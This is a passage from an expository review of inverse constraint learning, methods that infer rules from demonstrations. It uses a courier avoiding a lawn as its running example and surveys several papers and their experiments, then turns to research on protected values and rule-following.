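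The reduction from a ban is −ln(1 − p), where p is the share of trips that the current model predicts would break it. With a threshold of 0.1, the search therefore bans anything that is missing from the demonstrations but predicted on more than about 9.5 percent of trips. For the courier, the three reductions are 1.61, 0.22 and 0.06, so the search would ban the lawn and the car park but leave the loading bay open.

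This rule does not depend on the number of recordings, which seems to be a weakness. Once the lawn is off limits, the model gives the car park a 20 percent chance on each trip. A courier who was free to use the car park would go ten trips without using it about 11 percent of the time. She would almost never go a hundred trips without using it, but the rule would impose the ban in both cases.

### What the search found, missed and made up

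Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on simulated agents in a 9-by-9 grid. The agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, could move in eight directions, and got more reward for shorter routes. The hidden constraints included banned cells, banned actions and a banned feature. The search recovered constraints of all three kinds from 100 demonstrations.

The method did not detect the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so an agent would hardly ever have made that move even if it were allowed, and its absence was little evidence of a ban. A robot that learned from these demonstrations and then received a goal in the upper left of the grid could break the rule on its first step.

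The search also returned bans that did not exist. The share of false bans rose as the threshold fell and shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the demonstrations very closely even when many of its bans were false, so a close match is weak evidence that the bans are right.

Scobee and Sastry then analysed other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle in the middle of the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot-square cells and estimated the reward function from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The search marked enough of the obstacle's cells as forbidden to make a walk through it unlikely, but it missed some and wrongly marked three free cells. A lower threshold would have caught more of the obstacle but could also have marked more free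 cells.

The volunteers, however, walked round the obstacle because it was in their way. Scobee and Sastry define constraints to include both what is prohibited and what is infeasible. Their example is a car restricted by a legal speed limit and by an engine too weak for fast acceleration. The experiment shows that the method can find where people don't go, but it doesn't test whether the method can tell a rule from a physical limit. The difference matters for a robot with a stronger engine than the car it learned from, because it could accelerate faster but would still have to obey the speed limit.

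*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021), which extends the method to tasks where an action can have several outcomes, runs into the same problem with unvisited places. In a grid test, the first five constraints inferred were real. The sixth was false and lay at the very edge of the area the demonstrations covered, while real constraints farther out were missed. Under the model, the demonstrator would stray over the edge now and then but hardly ever go farther, so a lack of visits could suggest a constraint only at the edge.

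### Demonstrators who never miss a shortcut

The inference becomes much stronger if the demonstrator is a perfect planner. Then p is 1 for any better route, so a single trip that passes up such a route proves that something rules it out. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, had already built a method on this reasoning. The method takes as input the quantity that the demonstrator is trying to minimise, such as distance, and a model of how the robot or vehicle moves. It samples many routes with the same start and goal as a demonstration but a lower value of that quantity. Each of these routes must contain at least one forbidden place, and the demonstrated routes contain none. A solver then looks for sets of forbidden places that satisfy both conditions.

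A 5 by 5 grid has 2^25, or about 34 million, possible sets of forbidden cells. Chou and colleagues counted how many of these sets remained possible as they added demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Sets left if the learner only knows that visited cells are safe | Sets left if it also uses the cheaper routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

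The better routes that the demonstrator didn't take ruled out many possible sets of forbidden cells, but never left only one. Two cells remained in doubt because no better route in any task passed through just one of them. The learner could tell that at least one of the two was forbidden, but not which.

Chou and colleagues also proved, more generally, that if the demonstrator's steps have a maximum length, the learner can be certain only about an outer shell of the forbidden area, no thicker than that length. Any route to the middle has to pass through the shell, so a ban on the shell alone would explain why nobody reaches the middle. The courier's detour therefore can't show whether the owner objects to people on the whole lawn or only on the freshly sown strip around it.

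Human demonstrators sometimes miss shortcuts, so Chou and colleagues softened the rule for recordings of people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. They treated a route as certainly forbidden if it scored at least 10 percent better than the human's, and lowered that probability steadily to zero as the advantage shrank. The error was the highest in any of their experiments, which they had expected because some routes that the drivers had overlooked would count as forbidden.

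Many methods for constraint inference let an agent try out actions during training, so the agent may violate the constraint it is supposed to learn. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses the same reasoning to avoid this danger, learning only from demonstrations that respect the constraint. The learner first fits a model of how the robot moves. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, randomly changes the actions, and predicts where they would lead, so no robot has to carry them out. If the changed stretch would earn more reward than the original, including an estimate of what the robot could still earn afterwards, the learner treats it as a violation.

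Zhang and colleagues justify this with a short proof. If the changed stretch broke no constraint, the demonstrator could have followed it, continued in the best permitted way, and earned more than the demonstration did. But the demonstration was the best permitted route, so the changed stretch must break a constraint. The proof requires a perfect demonstrator and exact predictions. Zhang and colleagues expect neither in practice, so they use the result as a guide for selecting examples.

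On five simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues' method reduced violations by 35 to 97 percent compared with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learned from 200,000 recorded steps by agents that might have broken the constraint. The robots earned more reward on two of the tasks, but on the others some of the added safety came with lower reward. In four mazes, the overlap between the area the method marked as forbidden and the true one averaged 0.71 out of 1, against 0.43 for ICSDICE. The researchers marked the most suspicious 15 percent of each map as forbidden for every method, so these scores measure how well a method locates the forbidden area, not whether it forbids too much.

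### From grids to neural networks

Checking bans one at a time works for a grid but not for a robot whose position and speed can take any value. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list of bans with a neural network that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether each action is permitted in each state. Training alternates between two steps. An agent learns to earn as much reward as it can while avoiding what the network marks as forbidden. The network then raises its estimates for what the expert did and lowers them for what the agent did. If the agent keeps taking a shortcut that the expert never takes, its estimate falls until the agent stops using it.

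The network could also lower its estimates for everything the expert didn't do, which is a version of the problem with the unrestricted search. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalized every estimate below 1, so that the network learns few constraints.

They explain the idea with a cartoon of two bridges. A lion sits on the shorter bridge, so the expert takes the longer one, but the agent trains in a simulator without the lion. By learning from the expert, the agent can conclude that it must avoid the shorter bridge "for some unknown reason". The method finds that there is a reason but can't identify it, because a lion, a toll and a fear of heights would all produce the same estimate.

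A learned constraint can represent any difference between the reward that the learner assumes and the one that the demonstrator pursues, as one of their experiments illustrates. An agent on a rectangular track earned 3 points each time it drove onto a golden tile, and the designer wanted it to drive round the track. Without constraints, the agent stepped back and forth on a single tile and scored more than the expert, which drove laps. With the learned constraint, the agent drove laps too. The constraint corrected for a points scheme that did not capture what the designer wanted.

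Anwar and colleagues also tested whether the learned constraints were too broad. They trained the network on a four-legged robot that had to stay out of part of its surroundings, and compared their method with two simpler ones. One of these did just as well on that robot. They then transferred each method's constraints to two other robots, a simple point-shaped one and a four-legged one with two disabled legs. Only the constraints from their own method let the new robots perform like experts. With the simpler methods' constraints, the new robots never broke the rule but earned less reward than a robot that was given no constraints and whose run ended at every violation. The simpler methods had apparently banned far too much, which nobody could have noticed from the original robot's behaviour.

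### Keeping several explanations open

All of these methods can return a single set of constraints even when the demonstrations fit many. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) instead computes a probability distribution over possible constraints. Its method can learn from fragments of demonstrations and from imperfect demonstrators. The distribution also shows where the constraints are uncertain, so the learner can request more demonstrations there or plan cautiously.

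*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lets the user choose a level of confidence and returns a constraint that, with that confidence, is at least as strict as the true one. More demonstrations give the learner more confidence. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) ask people to rank groups of demonstrations, which lets the learner estimate how severe a violation is.

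A distribution helps a learner weigh only the explanations it includes. If the learner considers just two explanations for the courier's ten trips, a ban and no reason at all, and starts with equal probabilities, it ends up 99.99999 percent sure of a ban. If it adds the strong dislike and the settled habit from the first table, and starts with equal probabilities for all four, the same ten trips leave it with about 35 percent for the ban, 34 percent for the dislike and 31 percent for the habit. A distribution over which cells are forbidden therefore expresses doubt about where a ban applies, but not about whether there is a ban, unless someone has included the alternative explanations.

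### What the benchmark measures

The benchmark by Liu and colleagues has become a common test for these methods. They state the basic inference more boldly than Scobee and Sastry do, suggesting that if none of the experts visited some places, a learner can reasonably infer "that these locations must be unsafe". That holds only if the experts had something to gain by going there. Liu and colleagues met this condition by choosing tasks and limits so that an agent without the constraint tends to break it for extra reward.

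The results published in 2022 were mixed. None of the four methods tested was best throughout, and for two of the five robots every method broke the constraint in at least 39 percent of runs. On small grids where the real bans were known, most of the methods produced agents that behaved much like the expert but learned sets of bans that differed considerably from the true sets and were usually larger. The penalty on large sets had little effect.

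The benchmark also includes a highway task in which the other cars follow recorded traffic from German highways. The demonstrator is an artificial agent trained to obey a speed limit, because nobody knows exactly which constraints the human drivers were following. Liu and colleagues set the limit at 40 metres per second, or 144 kilometres per hour. They had tried lower limits, closer to those in most countries, but many of the recorded cars were already going faster at the start. The recorded highways had no speed limit, so the learner had to recover a rule that the engineers had added.

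The benchmark is a good test of whether a method can locate a constraint that exists, but it does not test whether the method would invent one. Every task has a hidden constraint, and no demonstrator avoids a place out of dislike or routine, so a method could treat every unexplained absence as a ban without lowering its score. It would be useful to add demonstrators who have strong tastes or fixed routes but no constraints, and to score each method by how many bans it reports.

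### Taking the reward as known

Every step so far depends on the learner knowing what the demonstrator would do without the constraint, and therefore on knowing the reward. For the courier, the factor in favour of a ban after ten trips is

(1 + exp(β × d))^10

where d is how much more crossing is worth to her than walking round. With d at 1.39 and β at 1, this gives the original 9.8 million. If she is paid by the hour and the time saved is worth nothing to her, d is 0 and the factor is 1,024. If d is 1.39 but the learner takes β to be 2, it calculates a factor of about 2 trillion. Modest errors about her wants or her consistency change the strength of the evidence by several orders of magnitude.

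Without assuming a known cost function, too many combinations of rewards and constraints would fit the same demonstrations. Chou and colleagues also make this assumption because, they write, representing the constraint as a penalty makes it unclear whether the demonstrator made a movement to avoid the penalty or to lower the true cost. The assumption therefore settles in advance whether the courier is obeying a rule or following her own preference.

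Anwar and colleagues defend the assumption on practical grounds. They argue that most tasks have the form "do this task while not doing these other things", and that the first half is often easy to write down. This seems right for a robot that has to cover distance, or a courier whose employer wants fast deliveries. But the first half describes only the purpose of the task, and a person doing the task also cares about her shoes, her knees and the view. Anwar and colleagues come close to acknowledging this when they describe a user's preferences, in their discussion of related work, as "constraints imposed by an expert on itself". Their method does find constraints under that definition, but a robot that doesn't share the expert's tastes has no reason to obey all of them.

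The study of the 16 volunteers suggests a better source of data for estimating the reward. If the learner has recordings of the courier from before a sign went up on the lawn, it can estimate her reward from those, and the baseline will already include her dislikes and routines. A later change in her route then points to a new cause, though that cause might be a new pair of shoes rather than a prohibition.

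Another response is to stop assuming the reward and learn it together with the constraint. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) criticizes earlier methods for requiring a predefined task reward, which demonstrations don't explicitly provide. Its method splits what it learns from the demonstrations into a task reward and a remainder that does not depend on the task, and treats the remainder as the constraint. This removes the need to guess the reward, but preferences that hold across tasks could then be counted as constraints. A courier may hate getting her shoes wet whether she is delivering parcels or going to lunch, so her dislike could end up in the remainder along with any rule about the lawn.

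## What do more tasks, settings and demonstrators reveal?

A prohibition stays the same when people pursue different goals, work in different places or have different tastes. Recordings that vary in these ways can rule out many explanations that one person's recordings leave open. For example, if couriers who don't mind wet shoes also keep off the lawn, avoiding wet shoes can't be the whole reason. But a custom that all the demonstrators share also stays the same, so this variation doesn't distinguish it from a prohibition.

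### Ten couriers instead of ten trips

In the earlier example, a courier who settled into a routine on her first day provided only one decision, which favoured a ban by a factor of 5. Ten couriers who settled into their routines independently provide ten decisions, which raises the factor to 5^10, or about 9.8 million.

Demonstrations from different people also help distinguish a ban from a dislike. Suppose half of all people hate wet shoes enough never to cross the lawn, and everyone else would eventually cross it if it were allowed. A long record without a crossing then favours a ban by a factor of 2 if it comes from one courier, and by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, if it comes from ten.

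| Explanation without a ban | Factor in favour of a ban from one courier | Factor in favour of a ban from ten couriers |
|---|---|---|
| Each courier has a routine of her own | 5 | 9.8 million |
| Half of all people hate wet shoes | 2 | 1,024 |
| Each new courier copies the one before | 5 | 5 |

In the last row, the couriers share a custom. If each new courier spends her first day following the previous one, only the first courier chose a route, and the other nine add no evidence. A learner that treated all ten as independent would overstate the evidence by a factor of about two million. This worry is realistic because people who do the same job in the same place often train each other.

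New errands, such as deliveries to a gym and a café, give a courier reasons to enter parts of the grounds that she never needed to enter on her way to the office. Any place she then visits can't be off limits, and any place she still avoids, even when this makes her trip longer or harder, is more likely to be. But she dislikes wet shoes on every errand, so more errands alone won't show whether she avoids a wet place because of that dislike or because of a ban.

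### One constraint for many tasks

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, build a method on this idea. Their example is a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. For a single task, the method is a game between two parts of the algorithm. The three nested searches that Hugessen and colleagues later simplified come from this method.

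1. The policy player looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while incurring no more cost, under the current constraint, than the expert's behaviour does.
2. The constraint player compares everything the policy player has tried so far with what the expert did. It picks the constraint that charges the policy player as much as possible relative to the expert.
3. The two repeat these steps, and the user keeps the constraint that does best on data held back for checking.

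Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, one of these constraints yields a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true constraint hardly any more often. The expert has to be safe but need not be optimal. But the proof only covers behaviour on that one task, and the learned constraint may still be wrong.

A constraint learned from one task is usually too broad, as in the unrestricted search for bans. Most methods make the policy player act partly at random, so it has some chance of visiting any place it can reach, and the constraint player gains by forbidding every place the expert didn't go.

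The multi-task version has one policy player for each task, each with its own known reward, and a single constraint that all of them must obey. The constraint player may choose only constraints that every expert satisfied. The earlier search wrongly banned the car park because the courier never used it on her way to the office. One recorded delivery to the gym through the car park would rule out that ban.

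The number of tasks needed to find the true constraint depends on how many unknowns it has. A constraint that gives a cost to each action in each state has one unknown for each state-action pair. An expert whose reward is limited by the constraint supplies one equation, because her total cost must equal the limit. Lemma 3.2 in the paper therefore requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs. Each must be someone who would earn more reward if the constraint were lifted, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. The costs are then unique except for their scale.

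Real data fall far short of this. A task with 100 states and four actions would need 400 such experts, while Kim and colleagues' largest experiment has ten tasks. People are seldom optimal, and many errands supply no equation because the constraint doesn't affect the route, as when a courier's destination is on her own side of the lawn.

Even 400 experts might not be enough if they all worked in the same environment, so the lemma seems too optimistic here. Potential shaping, applied to costs instead of rewards, changes every policy's total cost by the same amount. Total costs that were equal across experts would stay equal, so the equations can't rule out the shaped costs.

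Kim and colleagues call the lemma's assumptions quite strong and consider exact recovery the wrong goal, since a robot that will never have a reason to enter some corner of the grounds doesn't need to know whether it is off limits. Their weaker guarantee is that if tasks arrive at random from a fixed source and the learner sees enough of them, the learned constraint will on average keep the robot nearly as safe as the experts on new tasks from that source. The number of tasks needed grows with the square of task length, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. As recently as October 2026, Zhang and colleagues noted that methods of this type had few theoretical guarantees of recovering the true constraint accurately.

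Kim and colleagues' experiments used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. The experts travelled from starting points on the left to ten different goals on the right. A network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Combining the outputs of ten separately trained networks also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze, and the robot matched the experts' reward and safety.

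In simpler tests with one task, where the constraint could depend only on the robot's speed or only on its position, the method found the true limit. With noise added to the expert's actions, the method no longer found the exact limit, but the robot still did better than the expert and was just as safe.

The maze had walls, but the experts had no shared customs about where to go. If all ten had also avoided an open corridor out of custom, their demonstrations would have given the network the same evidence for a wall there.

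### When nobody's goals are known

Kim and colleagues' method requires knowing the reward for each task. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) remove this requirement in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. They assume only that all demonstrators stayed within the same limits, whatever their goals.

Their method relies on averages. Suppose one courier crosses the lawn on 60 percent of her trips and never uses the car park, while another never crosses the lawn and uses the car park on 40 percent. A robot that copied each courier on half its trips would cross the lawn on 30 percent of trips and use the car park on 20 percent. If both couriers respected every limit on these percentages, so does the robot, because the average of two numbers below a limit is also below it. The learner can therefore treat every mixture of the demonstrations as safe without knowing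 the limits or how many there are.

A robot that crossed the lawn on 60 percent of trips and used the car park on 40 percent would fall outside these mixtures. At least one courier crossed the lawn that often and at least one used the car park that often, but no courier did both, and there might be a limit on the two combined. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe. For any policy outside the mixtures, some combination of goals and limits would explain all the demonstrations and forbid that policy. Liu and colleagues therefore call the result a worst-case constraint, in contrast to the smallest constraint that would explain the data.

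The set of mixtures grows as demonstrations accumulate. If the demonstrators are optimal, and their goals come from the same source as the robot's later tasks, the robot eventually loses nothing by staying inside this set. Lindner and colleagues derive a bound on the number of demonstrations needed, and it is high. If the true safe set had ten corners, the bound would require 1,057 demonstrations for a 95 percent chance of losing nothing on a new task.

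This approach deals well with individual tastes. If one courier hates wet grass and another sometimes crosses it, the second courier's trips show that some crossing is allowed. But if no courier ever crosses, every mixture has zero crossings, and the robot will keep off the grass for good, whether the cause was a ban or a custom. The method also assumes that every courier obeys the rules, so if a single courier broke a ban by crossing the grass, the robot would treat crossing as allowed.

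Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to such mixtures can only replay what the experts did, and may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues' driving experiment suggests that this is partly right. Their demonstrations showed simulated cars only turning left or right at a junction, and the learner then had to drive straight on. Once it had about 200 demonstrations, it did so safely and well, because the method mixes totals, such as speed and time spent too close to other cars, and a new manoeuvre can have totals that lie between the old ones. With fewer demonstrations, the planner sometimes found no acceptable route, and the car defaulted to standing still before the junction.

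### Why one penalty cannot replace a shared limit

In a single setting, a suitable penalty produces the same behaviour as a limit. Lindner and colleagues prove that with as few as two tasks, there may be no single penalty that explains how people behave in both, even if the learner knows both rewards.

The courier example shows why. The owner again allows crossing on at most three quarters of trips, and β is 1. Crossing is worth 2 units to the courier on ordinary days and 5 on days with urgent parcels. The limit holds her to 75 percent on both kinds of day. To produce the same rate, a penalty would have to be 2 − ln 3, or 0.90 units, on ordinary days and 5 − ln 3, or 3.90 units, on urgent ones.

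| | Ordinary days (crossing is worth 2) | Urgent days (crossing is worth 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings under the limit | 75 percent | 75 percent |
| Crossings with no limit and a dislike worth 0.90 | 75 percent | 98 percent |

Recordings of ordinary days alone could never separate the two couriers in the table, but a few weeks of urgent days would. The learner would have to know how much more the urgent parcels matter, and would have to assume that the courier minds wet shoes equally on all days. Even then, a result of 75 percent on both kinds of day wouldn't prove there is a rule. A custom of crossing on about three days in four, or a routine that doesn't depend on urgency, would look the same.

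Kim and colleagues' method avoids the problem by learning one constraint with a separate multiplier for each task. Here, a crossing would always count as one unit, with a multiplier of 0.90 on ordinary days and 3.90 on urgent ones.

Lindner and colleagues' experiments suggest that the difference matters in practice. On grids with ten restricted cells, they compared their method with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, one of which knew every demonstrator's true reward. All three produced unsafe behaviour, while their method never did. At the junction, cars that had learned a penalty mostly avoided crashing, which would also have lowered their reward. But they ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward, and they broke the rules considerably more often when given a new task.

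### What has to be right for learning to transfer

A robot can rely on a learned reward function in all nearby settings and under all limits only if the function matches the true one up to a constant (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, Theorem 4.12). A nearby setting is one in which actions lead to slightly different results. However small the allowed differences are, two such settings exist for which only a function matching the true one up to a constant gives the right behaviour in both.

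For example, a learner might penalise turning left at the gate, because turning left led onto the grass, and offset the penalty with a bonus for stepping off the grass. This would fit the courier's behaviour perfectly. If the owner then paves the strip beside the gate, the robot still incurs the penalty for turning left but never receives the bonus, so it will avoid the turn for no reason.

A learner can't identify the reward this precisely from one expert in one setting unless it restricts the possible rewards in advance. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, such a restriction works when the permitted rewards don't overlap with potential shaping or with the costs in the rules. For the courier, this again means assuming that her likes and dislikes can't look like a rule.

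A second setting can do much of the work of that assumption. Cao and colleagues showed that two experts with the same reward may reveal it up to a constant if they work in sufficiently different surroundings. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a learner can check. Each expert's policy π determines the reward except for the unknown values v of the states. Since the reward is the same for both, the two formulas for it must agree for every state s and action a:

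(1/β) ln π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ × (expected v₁ of the next state) = (1/β) ln π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ × (expected v₂ of the next state)

With two experts, 100 states and four actions, there are 400 equations for 200 unknown values. If 199 of the equations are independent, they determine everything except a constant, whereas one expert leaves 100 numbers undetermined. In a test on a grid of 100 cells, the reward could be recovered because one expert moved at random 40 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. It could also be recovered from two experts in the same surroundings if one cared more about the future than the other.

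The result doesn't extend to preferences about things that change regardless of what people do, such as the weather. Observing more couriers wouldn't reveal whether they enjoy sunny days, because they can't bring sunny days about. But a robot may not need to know this. In a grid with changing winds, Rolland and colleagues never recovered the full reward, but four experts who had experienced different winds were enough to plan correctly for any other pattern of wind.

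These results require experts who want the same things, whereas the methods for learning constraints allow each expert to want something different. The results therefore don't apply to two couriers who feel differently about wet shoes. Rolland and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by watching one person as her surroundings change, but she then has to adapt fully to each change, and a courier with a strong routine may not. A limit would also cause trouble. The penalty that would have the same effect as the limit usually differs between settings, so the courier would no longer act as if she had the same reward in both. The equations might then have no solution, which would at least show the learner that something other than a common reward is affecting her choices. A custom of keeping off grass everywhere might go undetected because it could look like a common reward.

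### A penalty that fails at the next site

Learning a penalty takes fewer samples than learning a constraint, but Yue and colleagues show that it can have a drawback. In their example, an expert chooses a route worth 1 unit over a route worth 2 that passes through a forbidden place. To explain this choice, a learner must give the forbidden place a penalty greater than 1, such as 1.5.

The robot then moves to a new site, where wind and higher rewards change the values slightly. The forbidden route is now worth 2.5 and the permitted one 0.5.

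| | Value of the forbidden route | Its value after the penalty of 1.5 | Value of the permitted route | Choice with the penalty | Choice with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Permitted route | Permitted route |
| New site | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Forbidden route | Permitted route |

A larger penalty would be enough for this change, but a bigger change would outweigh it too. The learner can't determine from the original recordings how large the penalty needs to be, because every value above 1 fits them. A learned ban avoids this problem because no reward can compensate for breaking it.

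Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in four small grids. They raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15, and made the agent's movements less predictable. In the original grids, the learned penalties had produced safe behaviour after less training than the learned constraints. In the altered grids, the penalties led agents into forbidden cells, while the constraints kept them out.

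The guarantee for learned bans applies only to hard constraints, and it covers only forbidden places that would bring extra reward at both sites, because the learner had no evidence about places that offered no extra reward at the first. If some violations are permissible, changes in the surroundings can weaken a learned cost too, although Yue and colleagues argue that it still holds up better than a penalty when rewards change.

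If the demonstrator is acting on a dislike, the robot would do better to learn a penalty than a ban. If the courier kept off the grass only because of her shoes, she would cross it at the new site once crossing became valuable enough. A robot that had learned the ban would still walk around the lawn, even though nobody would mind it crossing.

### When the demonstrator could not have stopped in time

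A constraint learned from safe demonstrations can include places that no rule forbids. Suppose the owner bans only the flower bed at the bottom of a slope. A courier can't stop her heavy trolley on the slope, so she avoids that too. A learner sees that nobody enters either place and may treat both as forbidden.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, constraint inference recovers a backward reachable tube. This is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable whatever the agent does next, including the failures themselves. A person who never fails never enters the tube, so a ban on the failures and a ban on the whole tube lead to the same best behaviour. More tasks don't help to tell the two bans apart, because a safe demonstrator doesn't enter the tube on any task.

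The tube depends on how well the demonstrator can steer and stop. Qadri and colleagues ran Kim and colleagues' method on two simulated cars that had to avoid the same round obstacle. One could change its speed and direction about twice as strongly as the other. From about 200 combinations of start and goal, the method learned a region that nearly matched the obstacle for the agile car and a larger one for the sluggish car. Many earlier experiments used agile robots, which may be why researchers assumed the learned constraint was the true one.

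Constraints therefore transfer more safely from an agile demonstrator to a sluggish robot than the other way round, provided that the robot works out its own stopping distance. An agile robot that adopts a sluggish demonstrator's constraint will be needlessly cautious. For example, a delivery robot with good brakes and no trolley would avoid the slope because the demonstrator had a trolley.

Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from agents with different abilities, learning a constraint from each group, and keeping only the area that every constraint forbids. A courier on foot would walk down the slope and stop before the flower bed, which would leave only the bed off limits. They have not yet tested this method, and it would not filter out a custom that both groups followed.

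### Separating shared bans from personal tastes

The methods so far are either given each demonstrator's preferences or don't infer them. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to learn each demonstrator's preferences and the shared prohibitions at the same time, from recordings that don't identify the demonstrator. Their method repeats three steps.

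1. For each recorded trip, it estimates how likely the trip is to have come from each type of person.
2. It adjusts the estimated tastes of each type, giving more weight to the trips that probably belong to that type.
3. It searches for bans much as Scobee and Sastry do, but uses the recordings of all the types together.

A place that only one type of demonstrator avoids can't be marked as banned, because the other type's trips pass through it. In the main test, ten trips came from an agent that liked grass and ten from one that liked rocks, and water was off limits to both. The method recovered both preferences and marked the water tiles as banned. It also marked as banned several ordinary tiles that neither agent had happened to visit.

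On a grid of 25 cells, the method's error in locating the bans was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood search like Scobee and Sastry's and 0.36 for the neural-network method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. But separating the two types seems to account for little of this advantage. When Shah and colleagues ran the method with a single type of person, the error averaged 0.027 over 50 runs, compared with 0.023 for two types, and it varied between runs by far more than this difference. The user also has to specify the number of types in advance, which nobody would know for a large group of couriers.

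The test was also easy in one respect, because both agents disliked water and were also unable to enter it. The method gave water a negative value for each agent and also banned it, so it had two explanations for why neither agent went there. If the agents had merely disliked water, or had shared a custom of walking round it, they would still have left those tiles unvisited, and the tiles would still have been candidates for a ban. Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, the method will declare a tile forbidden when the experts "simply disliked" it.

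## How can a strict rule be told from one that gives way at a price?

One test is to raise the gain from an action and see whether people start to take it. Someone who merely dislikes the action should take it once the gain is large enough, while someone following an absolute rule should refuse however large the gain. But many real rules also give way, in an emergency or when obeying them becomes too burdensome, so a person who yields may still have been following a rule.

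### What a higher gain can show

On ordinary days, when crossing the lawn saves the courier time worth 2 units, even twelve years of recordings could not separate a ban from a dislike of 12 units. A week of very urgent parcels could separate them, because if crossing is worth 12 units to her and β is 1, a courier with that dislike crosses on half her trips and would go five trips without crossing only about 3 percent of the time. But a courier with a dislike of 20 units would still almost never cross. Refusing a large gain therefore shows that any gain that would make a person cross is probably larger than the one offered, but refusing a finite gain, however large, cannot show that no gain would.

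If she does cross, several explanations remain possible. The table gives the share of trips on which each of four couriers would cross, with β at 1. The second courier doesn't mind wet shoes, but the owner reprimands her for one crossing in ten. She loses 40 units with each reprimand, or 4 per crossing on average.

| | Ordinary parcel (crossing is worth 2) | Cash bonus (crossing is worth 6) | Medical emergency (crossing is worth 6) |
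|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes wet shoes by 4 units | 12 percent | 88 percent | 88 percent |
| She fears a reprimand | 12 percent | 88 percent | 88 percent |
| She obeys a ban with an exception for emergencies | 0 | 0 | Nearly 100 percent |
| She obeys a ban without exceptions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two couriers behave identically at every gain, so this test can't distinguish a dislike from a rule that someone obeys only to avoid a sanction. The courier whose ban has an exception behaves differently because she responds to the reason for crossing as well as the size of the gain. To detect this, a learner would have to find a bonus and an emergency that matter equally to the courier. Otherwise, her refusal of the bonus might only mean that she cares more about a stranger's life than about money.

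### Values that people say have no price

Some people say they would refuse at any price. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, used that term for values that resist trade-offs, especially with money. They proposed that such values come from rules about what one may do, so that people care about taking part in a transaction as well as about its results. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How serious are expressions of protected values?*, gave the example of people who think no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old-growth forest.

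Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues point out that such a person seems to act as if the protected thing had infinite utility, and they doubt that this idea is coherent. One difficulty is that an infinite penalty for destroying a forest is still infinite when multiplied by a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying one, so anyone who really had such a penalty could hardly risk lighting a match.

Baron and Leshner's participants claimed that quantity made no difference to their protected values, but they expressed those values less when the violation was smaller or less probable. They also resolved conflicts between two protected values much as they resolved conflicts between ordinary ones, although they tended to feel that such conflicts didn't happen in reality. Offering the courier a larger sum to cross the lawn is therefore a better test than asking her whether she would cross it for any sum.

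The way researchers ask can also affect whether the same person looks like a rule-follower or like someone weighing consequences. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* measured preferences with two methods. One reproduced the earlier finding that people with protected values pay less attention to quantity, but the results as a whole cast doubt on important properties of these values. Bartels (2008) found that when people judged a harmful decision on its own, their approval depended partly on whether they endorsed moral rules. When they judged both choices side by side, the total harm influenced their approval, but the distinction between doing harm and allowing it did not.

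Some rules are absolute in practice as well as in words. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) propose that societies adopt categorical rules to manage ambiguity about who is failing to cooperate, even where case-by-case judgement could give better results. On this view, the owner of the lawn might refuse all exceptions because he can't check whether each courier's emergency is real, even though he would happily let a courier cross in a genuine one.

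### Paying to obey a pointless rule

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, measured how many people obey a rule when obeying costs them money. Participants worked alone and anonymously, moving a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then to a finishing line. They started with one dollar and lost some of it every second. The instructions said that the rule was to wait for the green light, and that the fastest participants would earn the most. In the basic version, breaking the rule brought no punishment and affected no one else.

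Obeying cost participants about 48 percent of what they could have earned, yet 70 percent obeyed. Among participants who first answered questions about the earnings from obeying and from breaking the rule, 57.8 percent obeyed. The questions did not change the cost of obeying, so the share who obeyed depended partly on how clearly people saw that cost. A learner that estimated the strength of the rule from the first group would overestimate it for the second.

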